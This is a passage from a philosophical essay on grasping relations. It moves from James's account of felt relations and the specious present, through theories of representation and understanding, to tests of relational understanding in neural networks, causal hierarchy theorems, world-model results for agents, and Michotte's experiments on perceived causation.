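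James thinks that experience doesn't come in pieces. When thunder breaks a silence, we hear it breaking the silence, rather than hearing the thunder and then working out that it was quiet before. The same clap would sound different if it followed another clap. Similarly, the thought that a pack of cards is on the table is one thought, not a combination of an idea of the cards, an idea of the table and something that links the two.

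James thinks we feel relations all the time, but that many philosophers missed these feelings because they are hard to observe. He compares thought to the life of a bird, which alternates between flying and perching. The perches are images and sensations that we can dwell on, while the flights are feelings of relation, which vanish when we stop to inspect them. Feelings of relation are also easy to overlook because we have names for colours but not for what we feel when someone says "but". James thinks we should speak of "a feeling of *and*" as readily as of a feeling of blue.

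Green had written that no feeling is a relation. James quotes the remark in a footnote and inserts "[of?]" before "a relation". This is a good reply, because a feeling can be of a relation without being one, just as a thought can be of a triangle without having corners.

James also rejects Green's view that a mind must distinguish itself from whatever it knows. He says he might as well claim that he can't dream without dreaming that he dreams.

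In his chapter on time, James argues that to be aware that one event came after another, we need a single state of mind that takes in both. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had pointed out that our sensations can truly copy the world in one respect, because the sensation of thunder follows the sensation of lightning just as the thunder itself reaches us after the light. But as James says in the remark quoted earlier, a succession of feelings isn't a feeling of succession, so having the two sensations in the right order isn't enough for us to know that the thunder came second.

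He thinks we have such states because the present we experience has a short duration. He calls this present the "specious present", a term he takes from E. R. Clay. We experience it as a whole with an earlier and a later end, and only afterwards pick out its parts.

James uses laboratory work to estimate how long a stretch of time we can perceive directly. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt found that people could take in twelve sounds as one group if the sounds came between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds apart, or roughly four to six seconds in total. His pupil Dietze reported as many as forty when listeners sorted the beats into smaller groups, which James puts at about twelve seconds. For anything much longer, James says, we rely on counting, clocks and dates rather than direct perception, as when we judge that the first century is further away than the tenth.

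The shortest intervals provide better evidence for his distinction. The physiologist Sigmund Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they were only a five-hundredth of a second apart. But James reports that when signals and clicks come very quickly, we may be certain they were not simultaneous yet be unable to say which came first, or get the order backwards. So a person can receive two impressions in a certain order, and know there were two, without experiencing their order. These studies were small and relied on a few practised observers. But an experimenter can check a mistake about order against the apparatus, which isn't possible for most reports about what an experience is like.

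James accepts Cudworth's point that a mirror could reflect one thing after another without being aware of any sequence. But he denies that we need an inborn idea or a higher faculty to become aware of a sequence. For James, just seeing the hand of Cudworth's watch move involves experiencing an earlier and a later position together.

James doesn't explain why a fading trace should seem to be in the past. He suggests that every stimulus leaves some activity in the brain, which dies away gradually and overlaps with the activity that follows. But by itself, an overlap of *do* and *re* would give us only Husserl's chord. James admits that he can't say why overlapping brain processes should give us an experience of duration. He argues convincingly that something must be added to the succession, but he describes the addition more than he explains it.

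James's evidence for feelings of "and" and "but" also has a problem, since on his own account we destroy them by looking for them. Behaviour may not reveal them either. James describes a creature whose awareness, like a glow-worm's spark, lights up only the present moment. It could make sensible speeches while aware of only one word at a time, as long as some mechanism produced the words in a sensible order. James doubts that such a creature could manage a complicated life, but he thinks it is conceivable. If he is right, good answers about relations don't prove that anyone feels them, though they could still be evidence that the mechanism has states that stand for relations and uses them.

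### What is still in dispute

Whether relations are given in experience depends partly on what "given" means. A relation may be present in what reaches our senses without being something we experience, as with clicks that come too fast for us to tell their order. The answer probably also varies from one relation to another. James's account is plausible for a short sequence of notes but much less so for Locke's cassowaries, since nobody could tell just by looking at two adult birds that one had hatched from the other's egg. Cause is the hardest case. Hume thought we see only one motion and then another, and psychologists later tested whether people immediately see some collisions as causal.

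It is also unclear how much of the power to compare is learned. Even Locke treats comparing as a natural operation of the mind, and even Hume treats our tendency to form habits as part of human nature. But neither is the inborn idea of cause that Cudworth needed.

Locke and James also suggest different orders of learning. If, as Locke holds, we build up relations by comparing separate ideas, we should expect a child to recognise things first and connect them later. James thinks she first experiences a relation as a whole and has to learn to take it apart. She feels something moving across her skin as a single experience, for example, and learns only with practice to pick out the successive places it touched.

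## Present-day accounts of what grasping a relation requires

Philosophers from Cudworth to James mostly asked where our ideas of relations come from. Since about 1980, philosophers have worked more on what makes an internal state stand for something and what someone must be able to do to understand how things are connected. Both questions apply to machines as well as people. The answers differ in how much they require beyond tracking, and several are precise enough to test.

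### Carrying information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the account closest to tracking in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if, given the background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1 with the signal and lower without it. A working fuel gauge that points to the halfway mark carries the information that the tank is half full, but the same reading doesn't if the needle might be stuck.

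This definition allows for relations. When an L appears an inch before an R on the lamp recorder's strip, that arrangement carries the information that the left lamp flashed first.

But Dretske thought that having a concept requires more than carrying information. A photograph of a cup of coffee carries the information that the cup has coffee in it, but also how much coffee there is, how dark it is and what shape the cup is. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries only the first of these. Dretske thought that having a concept requires a state like the sentence, which picks out one fact and discards the details. The strip is like the photograph, since it records the interval between the flashes as well as their order. The device that rings a bell whenever it meets an L before an R, however far apart they are, keeps the order and discards the interval.

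Carrying information, like tracking in general, does not allow for misrepresentation. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske therefore held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can get this function through learning. Suppose a dog has an internal state that occurs when its lead rattles. The dog learns to run to the door because rattling has led to walks, so the state now controls what the dog does because of what it indicates. If a bunch of keys later triggers the state, it misrepresents them as the lead.

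### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), argued that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, rather than on what causes it. On her view, a state represents the conditions that the parts of the system using it need in order to do their job in the normal way.

Millikan and Dretske both discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points downwards as well as north, so the magnets steer the bacteria away from the surface water, which has enough oxygen to kill them. The bacteria don't need magnetic north for its own sake, so Millikan holds that the magnets represent the direction of safe water. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria's magnets will still track the magnetic field just as well, but they will misrepresent where the safe water is.

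A state can also represent something that it tracks badly. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn one another of danger, though they may do so mostly when there is none. Millikan thinks the slap still means danger, because diving for cover helps a beaver only when the danger is real.

On her account, a state has its function because earlier states of the same kind were copied or kept for their useful effects. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives a language model's states functions in this way, because it selects them for their effects on the output. If so, a model's state can be mistaken even when the model is responding to a text exactly as it always does. Awkwardly, the account also implies that a network identical to a trained one but assembled by chance would have no representations, even though no test of their present behavior could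 tell the two apart.

Millikan holds that some very simple states represent relations. A honeybee that has found food dances on the comb, and the angle between her dance and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. The bees that follow her need this match to find the food. But Millikan distinguishes such signals from human beliefs, which we can combine to draw new conclusions. A bee can use the dance to fly to the food, but she can't use it to work out whether one patch of flowers lies between two others.

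### A map with and without a reader

Distances on a street map match distances on the ground. They still match when the map is in a drawer and nobody is looking at it, but the map isn't working anything out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Greco's distinction between the object of understanding, in this case the layout of the streets, and its vehicle, the map someone uses to understand that layout.

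Robert Cummins, in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), argued that a representation has its content because it shares a structure with what it represents. One of his examples is a driverless car that steers by a slot in a card. As the car moves forward, the card slides past a pin, which follows the slot and turns the wheels. The bends in the slot match the bends in the track. If someone puts the same card in a car on another track, the card still represents the first track, and the car crashes because it is using the card to steer around the second.

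Matching structures are easy to find, however. We can pair any twelve pebbles with twelve railway stations and then call two pebbles "connected" whenever a line joins their stations. The pebbles now match the railway, but only because we defined "connected" that way. The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem of this kind for Bertrand Russell in 1928.

Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a relation counts only if the system itself uses it. The system's processing must respond to the relation among its internal states, and the match between that relation and one in the world must help explain how the system succeeds at its tasks. His main example is a set of brain cells in rats, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and these links seem to help the rat plan a route before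 it sets off. Bee dances for similar directions also resemble one another, but Shea doesn't think bees use that resemblance, because no bee compares dances to reach the flowers.

By this standard, someone who looks in a map's index to check that Mill Lane exists is using the map but not its spatial structure, since she would do just as well with a list of street names. If she works out a shortcut from the map, she is using the relations among its parts.

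### Grasping what depends on what

Accounts of understanding begin with what a person can do. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, notes that if knowledge were nothing more than reliable tracking, it would be good only in the way a thermometer or an automatic supermarket door is good. He thinks understanding requires grasping how things depend on one another.

Suppose a customer in a coffee shop bumps her table with her knee and her cup spills. Someone who understands the spill can pick out the bump as its cause, rather than the music or the colour of the cup. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm imagines an onlooker who notices both the bump and the spill but is too absorbed in the gossip at the next table to connect them. The onlooker has tracked everything he needs to know but doesn't understand what happened.

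Grimm describes this understanding as a map of variables, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. The person must be able to anticipate how changing one variable would or wouldn't change the others, not just agree that the map is correct. For example, if a knee bumps a table and spills a cup while music is playing, she should expect that the cup would have stayed upright if the knee had missed the table, but would still have spilled if the music had stopped.

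A case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard makes this harder to apply. A fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring burned down his house. The boy believes him and can repeat the explanation, but has no idea how wiring starts a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down without understanding why. Grimm replies that the boy understands a little if he realises that the house would probably still be standing had the wiring been sound, though the chief understands much more. This seems right, since most of us think we know why onions make us cry without knowing any of the chemistry.

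Emily Sullivan objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that understanding needs no special ability, because ordinary knowledge is already sensitive to how things might have been. Even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be disposed to judge differently if it turns green. But a state can be sensitive in this way without letting anyone work out the difference in advance. A thermometer would read lower if someone opened the window, though it cannot predict this beforehand.

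Grimm thinks understanding requires tracking, in the sense of a reliable connection to the world, as well as the right map. In his view, a person who correctly identifies a cause by reading animal entrails doesn't understand it, because she was merely lucky. His account covers only some of the relations on Cudworth's list, namely those in which one thing depends on another, as an effect depends on its cause or a whole on its parts. But the left lamp can flash before the right one without either flash depending on the other, so understanding "before" must involve something else.

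### How good a model of dependence must be

Grimm's arrows raise the question of how many a person has to get right. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén says that someone understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the dependence relations around it. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the more she understands. Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict, because a model that covers more may have to simplify.

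Dellsén also counts correct information about what does not depend on what as part of understanding. When Galileo argued that heavy and light objects fall with the same acceleration, people understood falling better because they could remove the arrow from weight to acceleration in their model. A camera filming the falling objects would have recorded their positions very accurately, but a record of positions isn't yet a model of what those positions depend on.

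Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that such a model can leave out too much. They use a standard pair of equations for the numbers of a prey animal, such as hares (x), and a predator, such as lynxes (y):

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The first equation gives the rate at which the number of hares changes. Hares multiply at a natural rate α, and lynxes eat them at a rate that depends on β and the size of both populations. In the second equation, lynxes increase by eating hares, at a rate set by δ, and die at a rate γ. The two populations rise and fall in cycles. More hares lead to more lynxes, which eat the hares until too few are left to feed all the lynxes.

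A diagram with arrows between hares and lynxes shows that each population depends on the other, but not that they rise and fall in cycles. The same arrows can fit a system without lasting cycles. If we add a term for hares competing for grass, the populations can settle at steady numbers, although the growth of each still depends on the sizes of both. Linnemann and Michels suggest using models that also show how much one quantity changes with another.

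Their second objection is that scientists understand a subject partly by knowing where their models fail. For example, the first equation predicts that hares would multiply forever if there were no lynxes, which no ecologist believes. Linnemann and Michels would add this kind of knowledge to Dellsén's account. Their changes improve the account while keeping his main idea, and they suggest that asking a person or a machine only whether one thing depends on another is too easy a test.

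Dellsén deliberately leaves open what it is to "grasp" a model, so we can't use his account to determine whether a computer with the right diagram in its memory understands anything.

### Grasping as recognising

Strevens's (2024) basic proposal in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* is that someone grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise its instances. Her grasp improves as she makes fewer mistakes and can recognise a greater variety of cases.

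Strevens describes a student learning why a block slides down a smooth slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes on it at right angles to the surface, and together these forces move it along the slope. The student has learned by rote to draw the slope's push in a diagram of the block, but she leaves it out or misplaces it when the objects are different. Strevens thinks she has only a slight grasp of this kind of force and will grasp it far better once she can find it in almost any arrangement.

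Strevens's account brings grasping close to tracking, because grasping depends on what someone can detect and not on what she can do with the result. He calls grasping "one-sided". A child who has just learned what a prime number is can check whether 41 is prime, so she has a firm grasp of the property even if she can't use it to prove anything.

The first of two restrictions Strevens adds is that recognition must not depend on other people's help. Physics laboratories once hired people to scan photographs for particle tracks. Some scanners may have been very good at spotting protons, but they did not know how to produce the photographs, so Strevens denies that this skill gave them a grasp of what a proton is. A language model that reads a description of two lamps may be in a similar position, since it relies on someone else's observation of them. A human reader also relies on the writer,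 but she could go and watch the lamps herself.

The second restriction deals with memorised lists. Strevens invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. Someone could memorise the numbers 17, 19, 23 and 29 and identify every thrime without knowing what they have in common. He therefore requires that the same abilities let a person think about a property and recognise it.

Strevens only outlines how this would work for relations. He suggests that grasping a causal structure means being able to recognise it when it occurs. That may bring his view closer to Grimm's than it first appears. If two bicycles look the same but one has a hidden motor, we can recognise what drives the wheel only by working out what would happen if, say, the chain came off. Watching is often enough to recognise that one event came before another, so grasping "before" could remain much closer to tracking.

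### Who loves whom

Someone who can think that Alice loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Alice. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity, and in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) they argued that neural networks couldn't explain it.

If thoughts are built like sentences, it is easy to explain systematicity, such as why anyone who can think "Alice loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Alice". Both thoughts have the same three parts, and whoever can put them together in one order can put them together in the other. But an engineer could build a network with one unit that switches on for "Alice loves Bob" and no unit for "Bob loves Alice". That unit might track Alice's feelings perfectly. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by imitating a system with sentence-like parts.

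Paul Smolensky gave the main reply, which he worked out most fully in 1990. He showed how a network can combine each item with its role using only lists of numbers. If Alice is (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), adding the lists gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so the sum doesn't distinguish the lover from the loved one. Smolensky's method also gives each role a list, such as (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved one, and multiplies each number for a person by each number for that person's role. Alice as lover becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), and Bob as loved one becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding these gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "Alice loves Bob", while the same procedure gives (0, 1, 1, 0) for "Bob loves Alice". A later part of the network can recover who has which role from either list.

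Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky that a network built in this way can be systematic but doesn't have to be. They wanted to explain why thinkers always are. This is a fair objection to his reply as a theory of the human mind. But to decide whether a particular network grasps a relation, we only need to know that a network can keep track of roles, because we can then test whether this one does.

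### Three tiers for language models

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and divide understanding in language models into three tiers.

The first is conceptual understanding. A model has it when one internal state unites the many ways the same thing can appear, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages. The case for such understanding would be weaker if the state responded just as strongly to any famous landmark, or if changing the state did not affect what the model wrote.

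In the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects such states to represent facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. It may also update them as things change, as a network trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to do with the board position. A model that only reproduced familiar strings of words, or kept giving the old position after a move, would not qualify.

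Principled understanding, the highest tier, requires a model to have found a compact procedure that connects many facts and gives the right answer in new cases. A small network found such a procedure for addition in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A model that answers its training examples perfectly but does poorly on others has probably memorised the training examples. If researchers disabled the supposed procedure and the answers stayed the same, that would also count against principled understanding.

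A model may have a useful procedure but still use a cruder one. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that models contain a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible.

The tiers don't correspond neatly to grasping relations. A model could unite every description of the bridge and still have no state for "before". Even in the second tier, the model may connect a state for the bridge to a state for "in San Francisco", treating the location as a label on the bridge. That would not show that it has a state for one thing being in another, which it could also use for a spoon in a drawer.

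### Four tests

These accounts suggest four ways to test whether a system grasps a relation. Researchers could apply them to a network trained to identify which part drives which in films of bicycles.

The researchers could begin with new relata, in keeping with Strevens's emphasis on variety. For example, they could show the network a film of a sewing machine with a foot pedal instead of a bicycle. If the driving part was larger in every training film, the network might just pick the larger part, so some of the new machines should have a small part that drives a large one. The network's success would be more convincing if the machines were more varied.

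The network must also get the roles right, as systematicity requires. On a fixed-gear bicycle, for example, the pedals drive the wheel on a climb, but the wheel can drive the pedals on a descent. A network that had learned only that pedals go with wheels would give the same answer for films of both. Since it could get half of the answers right by guessing, the researchers need many such pairs of films. This test doesn't apply to a relation like equality, which has no roles to swap.

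For Millikan, Shea and the later Dretske, it matters whether the network uses a state that stands for driving, and correct answers can't show this. To find out, researchers have to intervene causally, changing the state they think stands for "the pedals drive the wheel" to the one for the reverse. If the network uses that state, it should now answer that the wheel drives the pedals, while its answers about the colour of the frame stay the same. If no answers change, the state may be unused, like the map in the drawer.

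Grimm's account leads to a test of transfer to new questions. The researchers have only asked the network which part drives which, and now they ask what would stop moving if the chain came off. The question can't be a rewording of the old one, because the test is whether the network can draw a conclusion it was never trained to give. The network may fail for another reason, such as never having learned what a chain does. If the researchers rule that out, and the network has passed the other three tests, Strevens could still say that it grasps what driving is, as the child grasps what a prime number is, while Grimm would say that it doesn't yet understand how the bicycle works.

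## What a complete record of inputs does and does not settle

Suppose Cudworth is right that the senses faithfully pass on everything they receive, so that a system has a perfect record of its inputs. The record settles a relation if no two situations that differ in that relation could have produced the same record. For several of the relations on Cudworth's list, we can say precisely whether the record settles them.

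### Sameness

Two people in separate rooms each toss a fair coin. Let X be 1 if the first coin lands heads and 0 if tails, and let Y be the same for the second coin. Let S be 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The coins match half the time, so learning S gives one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Someone who sees only the first coin learns nothing about S, because the probability that the second coin matches it is one half whether it landed heads or tails. So X and Y each carry 0 bits about S on their own. Together they carry the full bit, because anyone who sees both coins knows whether they match. As with the equal divisions on Cudworth's dial, the record settles the relation although no single part of it does.

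Still, the system has to work out S from the record. One of the simplest ways to combine two readings is to multiply each by a fixed weight, add the results and check whether the total is above a threshold. Suppose the weights are w for X and v for Y, the threshold is t, and the total is above t only when the coins match. Two tails give a total of 0, so t must be less than 0. Two heads give w + v, which must be more than t. A single head gives w or v, and neither can be more than t, so w + v can't be more than 2t. But t is negative, so 2t is less than t, which contradicts w + v being more than t. So no choice of weights and threshold works, and the same reasoning rules out a total that is below the threshold only when the coins match.

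A weighted sum can produce S if the system first multiplies X by Y, because 1 − X − Y + 2XY equals S in all four cases. Linear probes rely on weighted sums, so if a network's activations contained only X and Y, a linear probe for S would fail even though those activations determine S. A probe that succeeded would suggest that the network had already compared X and Y.

### Order

The lamp recorder's strip records the order of the flashes. Suppose we replace it with two counters, one for each lamp. After each lamp has flashed twice, both counters read 2, but the flashes could have come in any of six orders, from LLRR to RRLL. A log that gives the time of each flash records the order, provided the clock is fine enough. If it records only whole seconds, two flashes a tenth of a second apart may get the same time.

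Even a perfect log settles only the order in which signals arrived. If Ann posts a letter on Monday and Ben posts one on Tuesday, Ben's may arrive first. To work out who posted first, the recipient also needs to know how long each letter took.

### Cause

A sealed machine has two lights, X and Y, on its front. Every minute, each light is either on (1) or off (0). In a very long record, X is on half the time and Y matches X 90% of the time.

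In one machine that would produce this record, a random device switches X on or off, and a wire carries X's state to Y but reverses it 10% of the time. In another, the random device controls Y, and the unreliable wire runs from Y to X.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both lights off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only X on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only Y on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
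| Y on after someone forces X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The first four rows describe everything we could learn by watching, and they are identical for the two machines, so a longer record wouldn't help us tell them apart. But if someone forces X on, Y comes on with probability 0.9 in the first machine and 0.5 in the second, where Y still depends only on the random device.

The record still limits how likely Y is to come on after someone forces X on. X would have been on anyway in half of the minutes, and forcing it on changes nothing in those. Both lights are on in 45% of all minutes and only X is on in 5%, so Y must be on at least 45% of the time and off at least 5% of the time. The probability is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that includes both answers.

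Knowing the order in which the lights change helps a little. If X always changed just before Y, we could rule out the second machine. But a hidden device might control both lights and change X first, in which case forcing X on would not affect Y.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three layers: what we see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) study how far answers at one layer determine answers at the next. They describe the world with structural causal models, which have background variables with given probabilities and a rule for computing each observed variable from other variables. Forcing a variable to take a value means replacing its rule with that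 value.

In one example, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease but kills the others. If doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, whereas 40% would survive if nobody took it. Yet 74% of the patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't, because most of those who take it are resistant. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

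Bareinboim and colleagues prove their causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one layer leave some questions at the next layer open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two layers. For any model, another model produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a related theorem using a different mathematical definition of a negligible set of models.

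Experiments can't settle every causal question either. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may survive only with it and the other half only without it. If a treated patient dies, the first explanation implies that she would have died anyway, and the second implies that she would have lived without the treatment. The trial's results fit both explanations, so they can't show which is true.

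The theorem still allows us to learn about causes from observations plus an assumption. If we know that someone tossed a coin each minute to decide whether X would be on, Y can't have been controlling X, and we can learn the effect of X on Y from the record. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* shows exactly which questions about interventions we can answer by combining observations with partial knowledge of what causes what.

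Fairly general assumptions can also help. Suppose a third light, Z, is unrelated to X, although both are related to Y. If Y controlled X, Z's connection with Y should have made Z related to X as well, unless two influences happened to cancel exactly. If we assume that such coincidences don't occur, we can conclude that Y doesn't control X.

The theorem supports Cudworth's claim that the idea of cause needs more than what the eye receives from the watch. But experiments could supply the rest, as when a child pushes a toy and sees it fall.

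### Parts

A complete record of a watch settles whether the dial lies inside the case, but not which regions count as parts. We could divide the watch by material into silver, brass and steel, or by position into an upper and a lower half. A repairer would divide it into the spring, the chain, the wheels and so on. Each division covers the whole watch without overlap. Similarly, we can divide the string 101010 into 10, 10 and 10, or into 1, 01, 01 and 0.

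A rule might pick out one division, such as the one with the shortest description, which would favour three copies of 10, but this rule isn't in the string. Another rule could count things as one part if they always move together, but the pedals and rear wheel of a fixed-gear bicycle do this and are separate parts. The repairer's division depends on what she could remove or replace and what would happen if she did. These are questions about interventions, so a passive record may leave them open for the same reason it leaves causes open.

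### Purposes

A blacksmith bends an iron rod into a hook for hanging a lantern. Elsewhere, a machine accidentally bends a rod into a hook that is identical to the first, down to the last atom. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. On this view, the blacksmith's hook has the function of holding a lantern and the other hook has no function, although examining the hooks would not reveal the difference. Millikan's and Dretske's later accounts of representation also rely on functions that come from history.

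A record that included the blacksmith at work would be more informative, but it might still not settle the hook's function. He would have made the same movements if he had been practising and had thought of using the hook for the lantern only afterwards. To know the hook's function, we need to know why he made it, which is a question about causes.

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the system it belongs to. If someone hangs a lantern on each of two hooks, the hooks have the same function on this account, whatever their history. To identify that function, we still have to know that each lantern would fall without its hook.

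### Records that include experiments

The two machines give the same record only if nobody interferes with them. Suppose a technician wrote in a notebook, "I forced X on a hundred times, and Y came on ninety times." Someone who reads the notebook can learn which light controls the other without touching the machine, but only by assuming that the notebook is honest and that "forced" has its usual meaning. Most collections of text contain many reports like this, so a language model can learn from other people's interventions.

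*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could also learn how to experiment by imitating an expert. The expert was a program that worked with five variables, A to E, whose connections changed with each episode. It first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The network learned to predict the expert's actions without choosing any of its own.

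In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The network then acted in new episodes in which D was the strongest influence on E. It experimented, discovered the connection and used it to get nearly the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In another test with ten variables, the network received a cue about which five mattered. It correctly experimented on those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

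These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training data already contained interventions and their outcomes, and the network could discover the new connection only by intervening during the test. Lampinen and colleagues also report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could apply such strategies to new cases after reading a few examples with explanations.

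### What capable agents must have learned

If a system performs well enough in a wide enough range of situations, we may be able to infer that it has learned about causes, even if we don't know how. Suppose an agent sees that X is on and can pay 70 pence for a bet that pays a pound if Y is on. It should accept if the probability that Y is on is above 0.7. If nobody has touched the machine, that probability is 0.9, so the agent should accept. But if it learns that someone forced X on, it should accept only if X causes Y. An agent that chooses well both with a machine where X causes Y and with one where it doesn't must therefore have some way to distinguish them.

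In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a general version of this. They consider agents that choose well after any of a large set of known changes to their environment, such as forcing a variable to take a value, reversing it, or choosing between such changes at random. They show how to use a perfect agent's choices to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its payoff. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

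The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as a bet doesn't affect the lights, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. The most demanding assumption is that the agent adapts to changes in every variable that matters. Few real systems are likely to do so, though Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge. They also point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. So an agent that adapts to all these changes must have had more than passive observations of the variables, such as interventions or suitable assumptions.

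*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on their environment and pursue goals made up of several steps. It proves that anyone who can see how a sufficiently good agent acts can work out the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. For different values of k, we ask the agent to commit to either "at most k successes in 100 pulls" or "more than k". A good agent switches from the second option to the first when k is around 70, which reveals the probability.

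If the true probability is P, the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a perfect agent, 101 steps and a probability of 0.5, this is about 0.07. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and can see everything relevant. It also assumes the agent never chooses at random. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

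An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. It can choose the action most likely to open a door without estimating whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.9. Even agents with longer-term goals need only predict the environment's next state. They don't need to represent whether X causes Y when both are part of the same state.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows in a deeper sense. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. We could recover the probabilities from the table, but no entry would have to represent a relation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent grasps relations in the sense of the working definition.

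Several papers from 2026 extend these results or explore their limits. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't observe their whole environment. It also shows that the theorem holds for agents that succeed at far fewer goals than the original version requires.

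In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a requirement that it do well on average. He shows that we can then recover approximately what the agent's actions would do, but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently. He also argues that when an agent can't see everything, different hidden mechanisms can lead to the same observable behaviour. Good performance then requires the agent to remember differences in its past that matter for its predictions, but doesn't necessarily reveal the hidden mechanism. He says Cifuentes's extension applies when the goals themselves are fully observable.

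An agent with narrower abilities may need to learn much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the environment is contained in the behaviour of agents that perfectly maximise a single reward, which is generally only part of the whole. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent across all the goals, its behaviour may fit a model of the environment that differs from the true one. We can still draw conclusions about particular steps at which it performs nearly perfectly, such as a bottleneck it must pass through to reach many of its goals. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If nobody forces a light on, an agent can bet perfectly on the two lights without knowing which one controls the other.

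## Experiments on how people and animals perceive relations

Cudworth claimed that the eye perceives no relations and that animals don't grasp any. Both claims are about what happens when people and animals look at things, so no theorem can settle them. Psychologists have since run many experiments that bear on both.

### Seeing one thing move another

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte published the classic work on seeing causes in 1946. In his best-known display, a black square slides towards a stationary red one and stops on contact. The red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. People usually say that the black square hit the red one and sent it off, rather than describing two separate movements. Michotte called this impression the launching effect.

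Michotte often relied on two or three experienced observers, including himself. In *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, White (2025) repeated and extended some of his experiments with two groups of 50 students who knew nothing about the research. In one experiment, the red square stayed still for up to a fifth of a second before moving. The students rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with three descriptions of what they saw.

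| Delay (milliseconds) | Black made red move by bumping into it | The same, but red "stuck" to black briefly | Red moved independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

A delay of even a thirtieth of a second weakened the impression of a clean launch. Michotte had reported that the impression vanishes at about 150 milliseconds and that the squares then seem to move independently, but White's students never agreed much that the red square moved on its own. White suspects that some of them reported what they thought must have happened instead of what they saw.

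A gap between the squares also weakens the impression. The average rating for "the black square made the red square move" was 6.3 with a gap of 3 millimetres, 4.0 with a gap as wide as the squares, and 2.7 with a gap of 9 centimetres. Ratings were slightly higher when the squares moved faster.

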